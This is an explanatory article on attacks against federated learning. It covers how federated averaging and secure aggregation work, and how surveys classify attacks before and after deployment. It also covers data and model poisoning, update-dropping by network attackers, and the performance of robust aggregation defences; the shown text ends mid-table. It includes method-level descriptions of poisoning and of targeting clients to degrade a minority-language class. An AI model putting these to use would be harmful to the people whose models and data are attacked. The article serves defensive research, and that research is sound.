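# Attacks on federated learning before and after the model is deployed

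## How a federated model is trained, released and used

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. The phones, hospitals or banks that hold the data, known as clients, train the model on their own records and send their changes to a central server, which coordinates the training and combines the changes into a shared version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One of their main examples was the phone keyboard, where the most useful training text is what people type, including passwords and private messages. Google later trained models for its Gboard keyboard this way. Apple did the same for Siri and its own keyboard, and other groups have built systems for hospitals' medical records and banks' fraud data,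 as Daly, Xiao and colleagues recount in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

Attackers can target a federated model before or after it is deployed. Their options depend a good deal on which version of the model they have and when they got it, and the training procedure largely determines both.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds. Suppose n clients have signed up. At the start of round t the server picks m of them at random and sends each one the current model, f_(t-1). This step is the broadcast. The model is, for this purpose, just a list of numbers, its parameters. Each selected client i trains it for a while on its own data and works out an update, U_i: the parameters it ended with minus the parameters it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old model. In the notation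 of Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*,

f_t = f_(t-1) + (η/m) Σ U_i

The sum runs over the m selected clients, and f_t is the new aggregate model. The factor η (eta) is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in the direction of the average.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, currently 2, and three clients. The parameter value that best fits the data is 5 for client A, 1 for client B and 6 for client C. Each client takes one training step that covers a tenth of the distance to its own best value, so A's update is +0.3, B's is −0.1 and C's is +0.4. The average update is 0.2, so the new parameter is 2.2 with η = 1 and 2.1 with η = 0.5. If the same three clients keep taking part, the parameter gradually approaches 4, the average of 5, 1 and 6, which is not the best value for any of them.

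The original algorithm gives more weight to clients with more data. A client with n_k of the n training examples counts for n_k/n of the average. (In that algorithm's notation, n is the number of examples and η is the learning rate inside each client, which is one tenth in the example above.) If C holds 300 examples and A and B hold 100 each, the average update rises to 0.28 and the parameter eventually settles at 4.8.

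In practice, clients take many training steps before sending an update to the server. Phones compute quickly but communicate slowly, and McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with ordinary synchronised training, by moving work onto the client. They also found that averaging two digit-recognition models produced a bad model if the two had started from different random parameters. If they had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. For averaging to work in this design, the server therefore has to send the current parameters to every client whose update it will use.

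### What the server sees of each update

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a simple text model with one input per word, where the parameters that changed show exactly which words the user entered. Secure aggregation addresses this with a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update.

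A simplified version uses masks that cancel out. Suppose A and B secretly agree on the number 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 9. Within each pair, one client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. A sends 0.3 + 5 + 2 = 7.3, B sends −0.1 − 5 + 9 = 3.9, and C sends 0.4 − 2 − 9 = −10.6. The server adds these and gets 0.6, the sum of the original updates, which is all the formula requires. A practical protocol draws the masks at random from a range so wide that a masked update looks like noise, and it has further steps to handle phones that drop out partway through.

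*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) explains that the server's computation for those steps grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limited the protocol to hundreds of users. Google's system therefore ran the protocol separately in groups of at least k phones, with k chosen for each task, and then added up the group sums without further protection. As a result, the server saw some sums that covered only part of a round's phones.

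The protocol protects against an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the rules but studies everything it receives. It does not hide the aggregate model, which the server builds itself. Because the server cannot read individual updates, it also cannot check them for tampering.

### Phones and organisations

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In a cross-device system, the clients are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them, and each will probably take part only once in a given training task. In a cross-silo system, the clients are organisations, typically two to a hundred, which are nearly always online and can join every round.

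Bonawitz and colleagues described Google's first production system for phones. A phone checked in with the server only when it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. From the tens of thousands that might check in during a given window, the server usually selected a few hundred and sent them the model. If too few reported back, it abandoned the round. Between 6% and 10% dropped out on average, so the server selected 30% more phones than the target number. Training a next-word prediction model with about 1.4 million parameters took 3,000 rounds over five days and used data from 1.5 million users.

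Later rounds were larger, but the typical phone still took part in very few. Daly and Xiao's team report that a Japanese keyboard model trained on Google's older system went through 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each over 38 days. In total, 8.5 million phones filled the 19.5 million places, an average of about 2.3 rounds each. Another 6.5 million phones received work at least once but never finished any.

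Federated learning works quite differently among organisations. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who build, study or use such systems. Usually, every client downloads the model in every round, and the next round starts only when all clients have sent their updates. Every deployment they came across relied on one trusted party for coordination, and every project ran under legal contracts covering matters such as the training protocol and access to the model. As Kuo and colleagues note, the contracts do not block attacks, but they give the other members a way to retaliate.

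Members can get a better model from federated training than from training alone. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) simulated five banks with synthetic payments, each with its own mix of fraud types. Models trained at a single bank reached an average F1 score of 0.643 (F1 accounts for both missed fraud and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The federated model reached 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the data in one place. The experiment assumed that all five banks were honest.

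### From the last round to the user

In the workflow that Avent and colleagues lay out for phones, engineers train several variants of a model and compare them, either on standard datasets or by sending them to held-out clients, whose data played no part in training. The chosen candidate goes through manual quality checks and then a live A/B test, in which some devices run the new model and others keep the old one. It is then released in a staged rollout, so that engineers can withdraw a bad model before it reaches many people. The application's owner sets this launch process, which would be much the same for a model trained in a data centre.

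The live test matters because engineers cannot look at the training data. Bonawitz and colleagues relied on it to catch models that had gone wrong, for example because the phones used for training were not typical of the phones in use. Their next-word model beat both an older statistical model and a server-trained network in such tests. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also reports live tests of new keyboard models against the ones already in service. Release is therefore gradual, with some users depending on the new model from the first live test onwards while the rest still have its predecessor.

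Cross-silo networks mostly just share the final model with all the clients, according to Kuo and colleagues. Each organisation then checks the model internally. One interviewee from finance explained that a new model needs approval and then continuous monitoring, since it may meet a target in testing and miss it later. Roth and colleagues recommend piloting their fraud detector in shadow mode next, so that it would score real transactions without affecting any decision. A bank could therefore hold the final model's parameters for some time before acting on any of its predictions.

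Google's current system for Gboard keeps the live test but changes the training that comes before it. In the older design, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), phones could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, coordinating the phones was laborious, and outsiders could not verify what the server did with the updates. In the new system, described by Daly and Xiao's team in September 2026, each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once. A public log lists the programs that may process them. A key service releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and only when they run inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware that shields a computation from the server's operator and can prove which code is running. Training still takes thousands of rounds, but they now run in the data centre on the stored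 uploads.

For the Japanese model, the new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm, an English model trained for three weeks instead of two months matched the production model on measures such as typing speed. It also met a stricter standard of differential privacy, which guarantees that the model depends only slightly on any one phone's data. Adding random noise during training provides this guarantee.

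Whether this still counts as federated learning depends on the definition. Avent and colleagues required raw data to stay with the client. They warned specifically against sending raw examples to secure hardware, because a hardware failure would expose more than if clients had sent only updates. The 2024 paper dropped that requirement and defined the field by the control clients keep over their data and over the programs that may use them. Daly and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that current secure hardware has known limitations. But a phone that only uploads data does not need the model during training, so the training process does not have to give an early copy to the phone's owner, who may be an attacker.

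### Who holds the parameters, and when

In the older cross-device design, and in ordinary cross-silo systems, clients get copies of the model before it is finished. Broadcast and release both send parameters to clients, but for different purposes. A broadcast sends an unfinished model for the client to train further, while a release sends a finished model for making predictions. Avent and colleagues call the broadcast models "ephemeral", and an honest phone does not use them for the suggestions its owner sees. But someone with full control of a phone can read whatever the server sends it, so a malicious client that takes part in training has a set of parameters before any user has the finished model.

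How much a participant learns about the model depends on the setting. A bank in a cross-silo network downloads a new version every round. The last one it receives for training, f_(T-1) if there are T rounds, differs from the finished model f_T by a single averaged update. That update will often be small by then. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, performance levelled off within three to five rounds, and training went on to round 20. A single phone receives only one or two versions, perhaps from early in training. Severi and colleagues assume an attacker who obtains the global model in every round, and in their version of the algorithm the server sends each new model to all clients. Google's 2019 system sent it only to the selected phones, so an attacker would have needed a great many phones to follow the training that closely.

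Researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can calculate how any change to an input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A released keyboard model is stored on the phone, where, as Avent and colleagues observe, a fully compromised device gives white-box access and a partly compromised one gives only black-box access. If the owner instead keeps the model on a server and answers queries, ordinary users have only black-box access. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms differently, with "black-box" for an attacker who has no access to the model and "grey-box" for one who can inspect it at a particular stage, possibly in an old version.

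When a federated model is offered as a hosted service, a client that helped train it can have more access to it than a customer does after release. The client has seen the model's parameters, at least in a late version, while the customer sees only its outputs.

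## What "before deployment" and "after deployment" mean

Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023) sort six attacks on federated learning by whether they come before or after deployment. The division appears in a short subsection of *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, a long survey of machine learning for sensors, phones and other connected devices in future mobile networks. They define a pre-deployment attack as one that targets the aggregate model before honest clients receive it, and a post-deployment attack as one that happens "after the aggregate model has been deployed to honest clients".

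| Attack | Phase | Attacker's goal | What the malicious clients do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Before deployment | Disrupt the aggregate model | Inject malicious data into honest clients' training sets |
| Dropping | Before deployment | Disrupt the aggregate model | Drop the network traffic of selected honest clients |
| Model extraction | After deployment | Obtain the model's parameters or architecture | Build local models that work the same way as honest clients' models |
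| Evasion | After deployment | Get past a classifier | Leave the model alone but trick it into false predictions |
| Model inversion | After deployment | Find private data | Use knowledge of the labels to recover honest clients' training data |
| Membership inference | After deployment | Find private data | Work out whether a record was in honest clients' training data |

The survey calls the last two simply inversion and inference attacks, and it misspells dropping as "drooping".

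By "deployed to honest clients", Ferrag and colleagues must mean the release of the finished model, since they put poisoning before deployment. The phrase could also describe the broadcasts that send honest clients unfinished versions of the model. But then deployment would happen in round 1, before any client had sent an update, and nearly every attack on training would be post-deployment.

Both definitions specify a time, but the one for pre-deployment attacks also specifies a target, the aggregate model. An attacker who extracts private data from clients' updates during training, without targeting the aggregate model, therefore meets neither definition.

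### Where the terms come from

The survey cites four works for its list of attacks. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues, 2023), written by some of the same researchers as the survey, classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal, strategy and choice of clients. Two others cover poisoning and backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that a chosen feature of the input triggers later.

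Only *A Taxonomy of Attacks on Federated Learning*, by Jere, Farnan and Koushanfar (2020), is a general classification, so it is the natural place to look for the origin of the terms. In the abstract, Jere and colleagues offer a taxonomy of recent attacks and argue for more robust threat modelling, but do not use the words "pre-deployment" or "post-deployment". The terms may come from that article, but the citation alone does not establish this.

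### How other surveys divide the attacks

Other surveys more often divide machine learning into training, when the model learns, and inference, when people use it to make predictions. Despite its name, an inference attack can happen in either phase, because "inference" there means deducing private information.

In *Threats to Federated Learning*, Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) classify attempts to "learn, influence, or corrupt the FL model itself" as training-phase attacks, which includes poisoning. They also include attempts to infer private information from one participant's update or from the combined updates. In their account, inference-phase attacks generally do not tamper with the model. These attacks either make it produce wrong outputs or gather evidence about its characteristics.

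In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) first divide attacks by aim, separating attacks on the federated model from privacy attacks. They then classify attacks on the model by timing, the attacker's objective, the part of a client's information that the attacker poisons, and how often the attack happens. Their training phase begins with collecting and preparing data, so tampering with a sensor before the first round counts as a training-time attack. They describe attacks on the model as attempts to modify its behaviour, but they include evasion, which they note generally leaves the trained model unchanged. They also say that training-time attacks can infer information about training data, although they classify privacy attacks separately.

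Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, likewise discuss data inference separately. They use "adversarial attack" only for attempts to degrade the model's performance, and split these into poisoning at training time and evasion at inference time. The split matters to them because a finished model works in much the same way whether its training was federated or centralised, so they expect federated learning to give attackers new openings mainly during training. They add that an attacker could combine a new attack on training with an attack on the model in use.

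Chen, Gui and colleagues (2022) give a third version in *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses*. They started from an earlier scheme with three phases (data and behaviour auditing, training, and predicting) and dropped auditing because most attacks fall in the other two. In their table, clients can carry out poisoning only during training, and evasion and model extraction only during prediction. Inference attacks and reconstruction attacks, which recover training data, appear in both phases. Chen and colleagues also argue that once the model works well enough, an attacker can begin prediction-phase attacks while the operator is still training it.

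These phases do not exactly match the periods before and after deployment. Between the last training round and the release, engineers may spend weeks on quality checks and live tests. Someone who alters the stored model during that time does so after training but before the model is in general use. By Ferrag and colleagues' definition, this is still a pre-deployment attack, which seems right because honest clients will receive the altered model.

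The schemes differ most clearly on membership inference. Ferrag and colleagues list it only as a post-deployment attack, Lyu and colleagues discuss it as an attack on training, and Chen and colleagues allow for both. A more recent survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), describes the passive form of membership inference as observing model updates, which happens during training. The same survey lists a related attack, subject inference, which aims to determine whether a particular person's data contributed to the model and requires access to the model after training.

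Suppose a hospital in a federated network wants to know whether a certain patient's record is in another hospital's training data. It could wait for the finished model and test how the model handles the record, or it could compare the models that the server broadcasts in successive rounds. Lyu and colleagues explain that the difference between two consecutive models reflects the combined updates of all the participants, and that an attacker can subtract its own update.

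In the earlier example with three clients, the parameter moved from 2 to 2.2, with η = 1. If client B is the attacker and knows that three clients took part, it can multiply the change of 0.2 by three to get 0.6, the sum of the updates. It then subtracts its own update of −0.1 and learns that the updates of A and C add up to 0.7. With millions of parameters instead of one, such a sum can contain a lot of information about the clients' data. The hospital learns the same secret about the patient from either attack, but only the attack on the finished model fits the definition of a post-deployment attack.

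### Problems with the survey's wording

Ferrag and colleagues say that all six attacks on their list compromise the privacy of honest clients' data, but their table gives different goals for most of them. Poisoning and dropping disrupt the aggregate model, and evasion produces false predictions. None of these attacks needs to reveal anyone's data. The table gives the goal of model extraction as obtaining the model's parameters or architecture, while the accompanying text gives it as extracting private data.

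Some attacks use poisoning to violate privacy. Lyu and colleagues describe an active form of membership inference, in which a malicious client sends altered updates so that the shared model reveals more about other participants' data. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* also lists attacks that combine poisoning with inference. These are special cases, though. The survey's entry for poisoning describes an attacker who wants to stop the aggregate model from working properly.

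The survey's account of poisoning is also questionable. It says malicious clients inject data into the training sets of honest clients, but a malicious client can more simply poison its own data, which it already controls. Lyu and colleagues give the example of clients that relabel every handwritten 1 in their own data as a 7, and they note that any participant can carry out data poisoning.

However, the survey's version has some support. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues report that Sun and others distinguish direct from indirect poisoning. In a direct attack, the attacker can reach the clients it wants to harm and puts the poisoned data there. In an indirect attack, it cannot reach them, so it trains on poisoned data itself and relies on the aggregate model to pass the damage on to them. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call direct attacks the most common in the literature, because most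 papers assume the attacker has this access.

Much of the disagreement is probably about which clients count as honest. In the 2023 poisoning paper by Ferrag and colleagues, the step-by-step procedure has malicious clients insert poisoned examples into their local datasets. Elsewhere in the paper, the attacker selects honest clients "to be malicious" and decides which of them to inject data into. These honest clients can be read as devices that the attacker takes over. Once taken over, a device is a malicious client in the sense used here, and it poisons its own data.

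An attacker can also feed bad data to a client without taking it over. For example, the attacker could send misleading traffic to a device that learns to detect intrusions from the traffic it receives. The device would still follow the protocol and run the correct software, so a check on its software would find nothing wrong. The survey's description fits this case well, but not poisoning in general.

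The table also lists malicious clients as the attackers in all six cases, which is too narrow after release, when anyone who can use the model may be an attacker. Lyu and colleagues include users of a finished model among the possible outsiders. Chen and colleagues describe extraction as a customer querying a hosted model until the answers are enough to build a copy. A client that has received the released parameters has little reason to do this because it already has the model.

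### When the attacker acts, when the model changes and when harm occurs

"Before deployment" can refer to when the attacker acts, when the model changes or when someone suffers harm. These events can be months apart. An attacker might corrupt a client's data in January, the server might average the resulting update into the model in March, and the first user might rely on a wrong prediction in June.

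Evasion can also span a long period, because the attacker uses the altered input after release but may have designed it much earlier. Lyu and colleagues point out that a malicious client can use a broadcast model to prepare evasion attacks with white-box access. If we classified attacks by when the attacker started work, this would be a pre-deployment attack, even though the attacker never interferes with training.

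Training changes the parameters in every round, so an attack changes the model when it makes the parameters differ from those that honest training would have produced. Dropping an update can do this even though the attacker adds nothing to the model. In the three-client example, suppose an attacker blocks C's update. The server averages A's +0.3 and B's −0.1, so the parameter moves to 2.1 instead of 2.2. If C stays blocked, the parameter approaches 3 instead of 4. The model is then wrong for the group as a whole, even though every update the server receives is genuine.

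A change made during training may also fade or grow before release. In a 2023 poisoning experiment, Ferrag and colleagues trained a detector to classify network traffic as normal or as one of 14 kinds of attack. When the clients' data differed and no client was malicious, accuracy reached 94.18% after ten rounds. With three honest and seven malicious clients, it ended at 30.04%, which they present in the abstract as the effect of the attack. But accuracy had been 93.99% in round 9, and it fluctuated between about 12% and 94% over the ten rounds.

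The swings also appeared with fewer malicious clients. When clients had similar data and three out of ten were malicious, accuracy was 20.91% in round 9 and 94.33% in round 10, compared with 94.93% at the end of training without an attack. Releasing the model one round earlier or later could have given a very different result. Damage to an intermediate model may therefore not last, which is a good reason to examine the parameters that clients finally receive. However, a good score in the final round does not prove that the attack left no trace, because overall accuracy can miss damage to a single class.

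Harm can also occur before release. A poisoned model harms its users when its predictions are wrong, which is mostly after release, though users in a live test may be affected sooner. A client whose data leak through an update is harmed during training, as soon as the attacker recovers the data.

### A working test

An attack is pre-deployment if it changes the parameters that will be released, and post-deployment if it takes them as fixed. This distinction reliably separates most attacks. It already appears in surveys that divide attacks by phase, where Lyu et al. and Rodríguez-Barroso et al. both observe that inference-phase attacks generally leave the model unmodified. Using it as the main criterion removes the need to know when the attacker began preparing.

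The test gives the same grouping as the survey for the six attacks. The table also shows the three times and has a seventh row for an attack the survey leaves out.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Effect on the released parameters | When harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Before or during training | Changes them | Mostly after release |
| Dropping | During training | Changes them by excluding some clients' updates | Mostly after release |
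| Evasion | After release, sometimes with earlier preparation | None | After release |
| Model extraction | After release | None | After release |
| Model inversion | After release | None | After release |
| Membership inference on the finished model | After release | None | After release |
| Privacy attack on updates, by observation only | During training | None | During training |

The test is more useful for cases that the dates leave unclear. An attacker who prepares an evasion attack on a broadcast model uses that copy as a stand-in for the finished model. This attack is post-deployment because it does not alter what honest clients will receive. Planting a backdoor is a pre-deployment attack because the attacker puts it into the parameters during training, even if it does no visible harm until months after release.

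Whether an attack is pre-deployment or post-deployment depends on which release it targets, because operators often train a new version while clients are using the current one. If an attacker poisons the training updates for version 2, the attack is pre-deployment for version 2, even though every client already has version 1. If the same attacker also fools version 1 with altered inputs, that is a separate, post-deployment attack. In a staged rollout, some clients receive the finished model before others, but they all receive the same parameters. Studying the model on an early recipient's phone in order to attack later recipients is therefore still a post-deployment attack, because the attacker takes those parameters as fixed.

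Privacy attacks on updates during training fit neither half of the test. In gradient inversion, for example, the attacker reconstructs a client's training data from the update the client sent. An attacker who only observes the update does not change the released parameters, and the attack does not take them as fixed because it does not use them. If the operator abandoned the project after round 3 without releasing a model, the attacker would still have the data reconstructed from those rounds. Another reason to leave this kind of reconstruction out of a table where every attacker is a malicious client is that Lyu and colleagues list it as an attack by the server. It needs a separate category for attacks on privacy during training.

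Active membership inference partly belongs in the same category. The attacker wants to learn about someone's data during training and may have no interest in the finished model. But they do this by sending altered updates, and some of the resulting change may remain in the parameters at release. If it does, honest clients receive a model changed by the attack, so the attack is both pre-deployment by the test and an attack on privacy during training.

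## Poisoning and dropped updates

An attacker can change the aggregate model before release by poisoning it with corrupted training data or corrupted updates. An attacker on the network can also drop honest clients' updates, so they never reach the average. Most of the research concerns poisoning. Severi and colleagues described their 2022 work on dropping as the first study of network attackers in federated learning.

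### Corrupted data and corrupted updates

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data on the clients it controls. Researchers often test this with label flipping. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that replaces each label c with C − c − 1, where C is the number of classes. With the ten digits, every 0 becomes a 9 and every 3 becomes a 6. The client trains normally on these false labels, and its update pulls the model towards them.

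In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. In the simplest form, sign flipping, a client whose training gives +0.3 sends −0.3, so the model moves away from what the client's data support. The attacker may not need to control a client. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a software benchmark for attacks and defences, includes outsiders who intercept updates on their way to the server and change them.

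Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom because a malicious client can send any update, not just one produced by training on false labels. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) compared model and data poisoning on a digit-recognition task with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. A sophisticated data-poisoning method with full knowledge of every client's data ran for ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 bad examples, equal to 4% of the training set. With plain averaging, these examples raised the model's error rate from 10% to 15%. Altered updates raised it to 54%, even when the attacker knew only the data on its own 20 clients.

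### General damage and damage to one class

An untargeted attack, or availability attack, makes the model worse at everything. A targeted attack changes the model's behavior only on certain inputs, such as those of one class or those with a backdoor's trigger, and preserves its performance on other inputs as much as possible.

General damage is worse for users but much easier to notice. A bank that finds a new fraud detector wrong half the time in testing will not use it. Severi and his co-authors left untargeted poisoning out of their study because existing defences can detect it. Damage to one class can get past the checks before release. If a model recognises ten equally common classes perfectly and then stops recognising one of them, its overall accuracy is still 90%.

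One malicious client may be enough for a targeted attack. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) reports experiments with 3, 10 and 30 clients in which a single malicious client made the model clearly more accurate on two chosen classes than on the others. The effect was strongest with three clients.

### Means, medians and clipping

Plain averaging puts no limit on how far a single client can shift the mean update. Suppose ten clients take part in a round, and the model has one parameter. Nine honest clients send +1 and a malicious client sends −19. The updates add up to −10, so the mean is −1, and the malicious client has reversed the direction of training. If it had sent −109, the mean would have been −10.

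Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that does set a limit. Three rules appear in most of the literature:

- **The median** is the middle value when the server sorts the updates. Here it is +1.
- **The trimmed mean** leaves out the highest and lowest few values and averages the rest. If the server removes one value from each end, it discards the −19 and one of the +1s. The other eight average +1.
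- **Krum** picks the single update that is closest to its neighbours. If up to c of m clients may be malicious, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the m − c − 2 nearest others. With ten clients and one suspected attacker, that means seven neighbours. Each honest update has seven neighbours at distance 0 and scores 0. The malicious update is 20 away from all the others and scores 7 × 400 = 2,800. Krum therefore picks a +1.

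The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum measures the distance between whole updates.

Clipping keeps every update, but the server scales down any that exceed a maximum size. With a maximum of 1, the −19 becomes −1 and the mean is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The attacker still slows training slightly but can no longer reverse it.

All these methods need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones. In *Power to the Clients* (2025), clipping stopped a single attacking client but failed when the attackers formed a majority. If six of the ten clients in the example are malicious, their clipped updates add up to −6 and the honest clients' updates add up to +4, so the mean is (−6 + 4)/10 = −0.2. The median also fails, because both middle values come from malicious clients.

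Robust rules have other drawbacks. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. They can also make the model worse when nobody is attacking. In one of Fang's digit-recognition tests without an attack, the error rate was 4% with the plain mean, 6% with the median or trimmed mean and 11% with Krum. Han's team found that nearly all existing defences reduce accuracy when there is no attack. They consider this impractical because real attacks are rare, and recommend defences that switch on only after detecting an attack.

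### Why unlike data make outliers hard to judge

The example assumes that the honest clients agree. When they don't, the same rules can remove most or all of an honest client's contribution, because the server receives only ten numbers and has no way to tell which came from honest clients. If the −19 came from an honest hospital, the only one in the network that treats a certain disease, the correct average would be −1. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum would all still give +1, as if the hospital had not taken part, and clipping would give 0.8, which is hardly better.

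Malicious updates are also harder to detect when honest clients differ. If honest updates range from −4 to +6, a malicious −4 doesn't look unusual. Fang and colleagues found that error rates under most of their attacks rose as clients' data became less alike, and suggested that more varied honest updates leave more room for attacks.

The training schedule can cause the same problem. In semi-asynchronous training, the server combines whatever updates have arrived without waiting for slow clients. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *PoiSAFL* that honest updates are less consistent in this setting and that defences borrowed from other designs give "a false sense of security".

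The server can avoid comparing clients with one another if it has some trustworthy data of its own. Kritharakis et al. propose a defence in which the server measures each client's loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) on such data, sorts the clients' models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. By their analysis, this requires only one honest client rather than an honest majority.

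However, the method assumes that honest clients' data resemble the server's. The hospital with the rare disease might still score badly if the server's data contain no cases of it. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) report in *DROP* that differences between clients' data also remain a challenge for defences against backdoors, including their own. *EnCAgg* (2026) proposes a new rule based on clustering.

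### The 2019 attacks on robust aggregation

The median and the trimmed mean already had mathematical guarantees when Fang and colleagues began. The guarantees describe how fast the error shrinks as clients gain more data, but they leave out constant factors, so the actual error can still be large. Earlier model-poisoning studies had attacked only the plain mean. Fang's team designed attacks on the robust rules as well and tested them with 100 simulated clients, 20 of them malicious.

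The table gives error rates for neural networks on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and classifying images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. The attacker who altered updates knew the server's rule but not the honest clients' data.

| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, flipped labels | Digits, altered updates | Tissue, no attack | Tissue, altered updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
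| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 29% | 73% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 17% | 57% |

Krum did worst on the digits, probably because it takes the whole new model from one client, while the other two rules combine several. Label flipping did little harm on the digits except with the median, so a defence tested only against label flipping would have looked much safer than it was. The attacks became effective once more than about 10% to 15% of clients were malicious.

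The operator can reduce the damage by choosing which round's model to release. When Fang's team picked the model with the lowest test error instead of the last one, the error rate on the digits under attack fell from 28% to 11% with the median, but only from 75% to 69% with Krum. This setup favored the defense, since the team used the test data to choose the model.

Another defense discards the updates that most increase the loss on 100 clean examples. For a simpler digit model with the trimmed mean, this cut the error rate from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. With Krum, the error rate fell only from 72% to 58%.

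### How researchers test defences

Such results depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found six common problems:

- About 30% tested only on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, which is hard to poison because the task is so easy.
- About half gave all clients a similar mix of data.
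- About 40% used a slow training method in which clients take only one step per round.
- Only 24% tested a cross-device setting.
- About 40% used simple attacks, such as label flipping or random noise.
- Only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

Khan and his co-authors then repeated tests on three defences. They ran the 2019 attack against the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. When clients trained by federated averaging, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but the drop reached 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Tests on MNIST alone would have suggested that the trimmed mean works.

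The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose actual updates differ too much from the predictions. On slightly altered versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images), it detected every malicious client and raised no false alarms. On FEMNIST, where each client has a different person's handwriting, it detected none, because the honest updates varied more and the malicious ones did not stand out. Khan's team also designed an attack against FLDetector, and some malicious clients escaped detection in nearly every setting.

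They tested the effect of differences between clients' data on Fashion-MNIST, dividing the images in a way that resembles real federated data. As the clients' data became less alike, the trimmed mean's accuracy without an attack fell only from 88% to 86%. Under the 2019 attack it fell from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51%.

Overall accuracy can also understate the damage from an attack. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where one class had ten times as many training images as each of the others, an attack cut overall accuracy from 68% to 48% and the average of the ten classes' accuracies from 52% to 27%. Overall accuracy fell less because the large class dominated it and lost less accuracy than the small ones.

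The third defence, FedRecover, is the only one in Khan's classification that works after training. It tries to repair a poisoned model by estimating what the honest updates would have been. In one test it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with only honest clients and the same amount of communication reached about 80%.

These problems bias the results in different directions. Easy datasets, similar clients and weak attacks make defences look better than they are. Slow training makes attacks look stronger, and the usual assumption that 20% of clients are malicious may do the same. In a simulation with about 300,000 clients, the 2019 attack had no effect on the plain mean when fewer than 2% were malicious. The survey therefore gives good reason to distrust many published claims of robustness, but it does not show that deployed systems are easy to poison.

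### Blocking the clients that matter

Severi and colleagues consider an attacker who can block some clients' traffic, for example by jamming a wireless connection or taking over a router. A government might do this to stop a keyboard model from learning a minority language. If the people who type in that language live in one region, their traffic may pass through equipment the government controls.

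The attacker must first find out which clients help the model perform well on the target class. In Severi et al.'s method, the attacker collects some examples of that class and joins as a client to obtain the global model in each round. After each round, it measures how much the model's loss on the examples has fallen and gives every client that took part the same credit for the fall. It then averages each client's credits over the rounds that client joined.

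For example, suppose two clients take part in each round. The loss falls by 0.6 when A and B take part, by 0 when B and C do, and by 0.6 when A and C do. A's average is 0.6, while B and C average 0.3 each. The attacker would therefore block A.

This works even when traffic is encrypted, because the attacker only needs to know who took part. If traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can read each update and test it separately, which is faster and more accurate. Severi's team did not expect to find unencrypted traffic in practice, but included that case to measure the greatest possible damage.

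The simulated networks had 60 or 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In the main experiments, 15 clients held all the examples of the target class. On DBPedia, a set of short texts in 14 categories, the attacker identified all 15 by round 20 when traffic was unencrypted. With encryption, it found an average of 11.75 by round 70. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, encryption reduced the number found by round 70 from 14 to 7. In the encrypted experiments, the attacker watched for 30 rounds before it started blocking clients.

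The table shows the final accuracy on the target class. Training lasted 100 rounds for EMNIST and 200 for the others.

| Dataset | No attack | 5 random clients dropped | 5 targeted, encrypted | 5 targeted, unencrypted | 15 targeted, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 71% |
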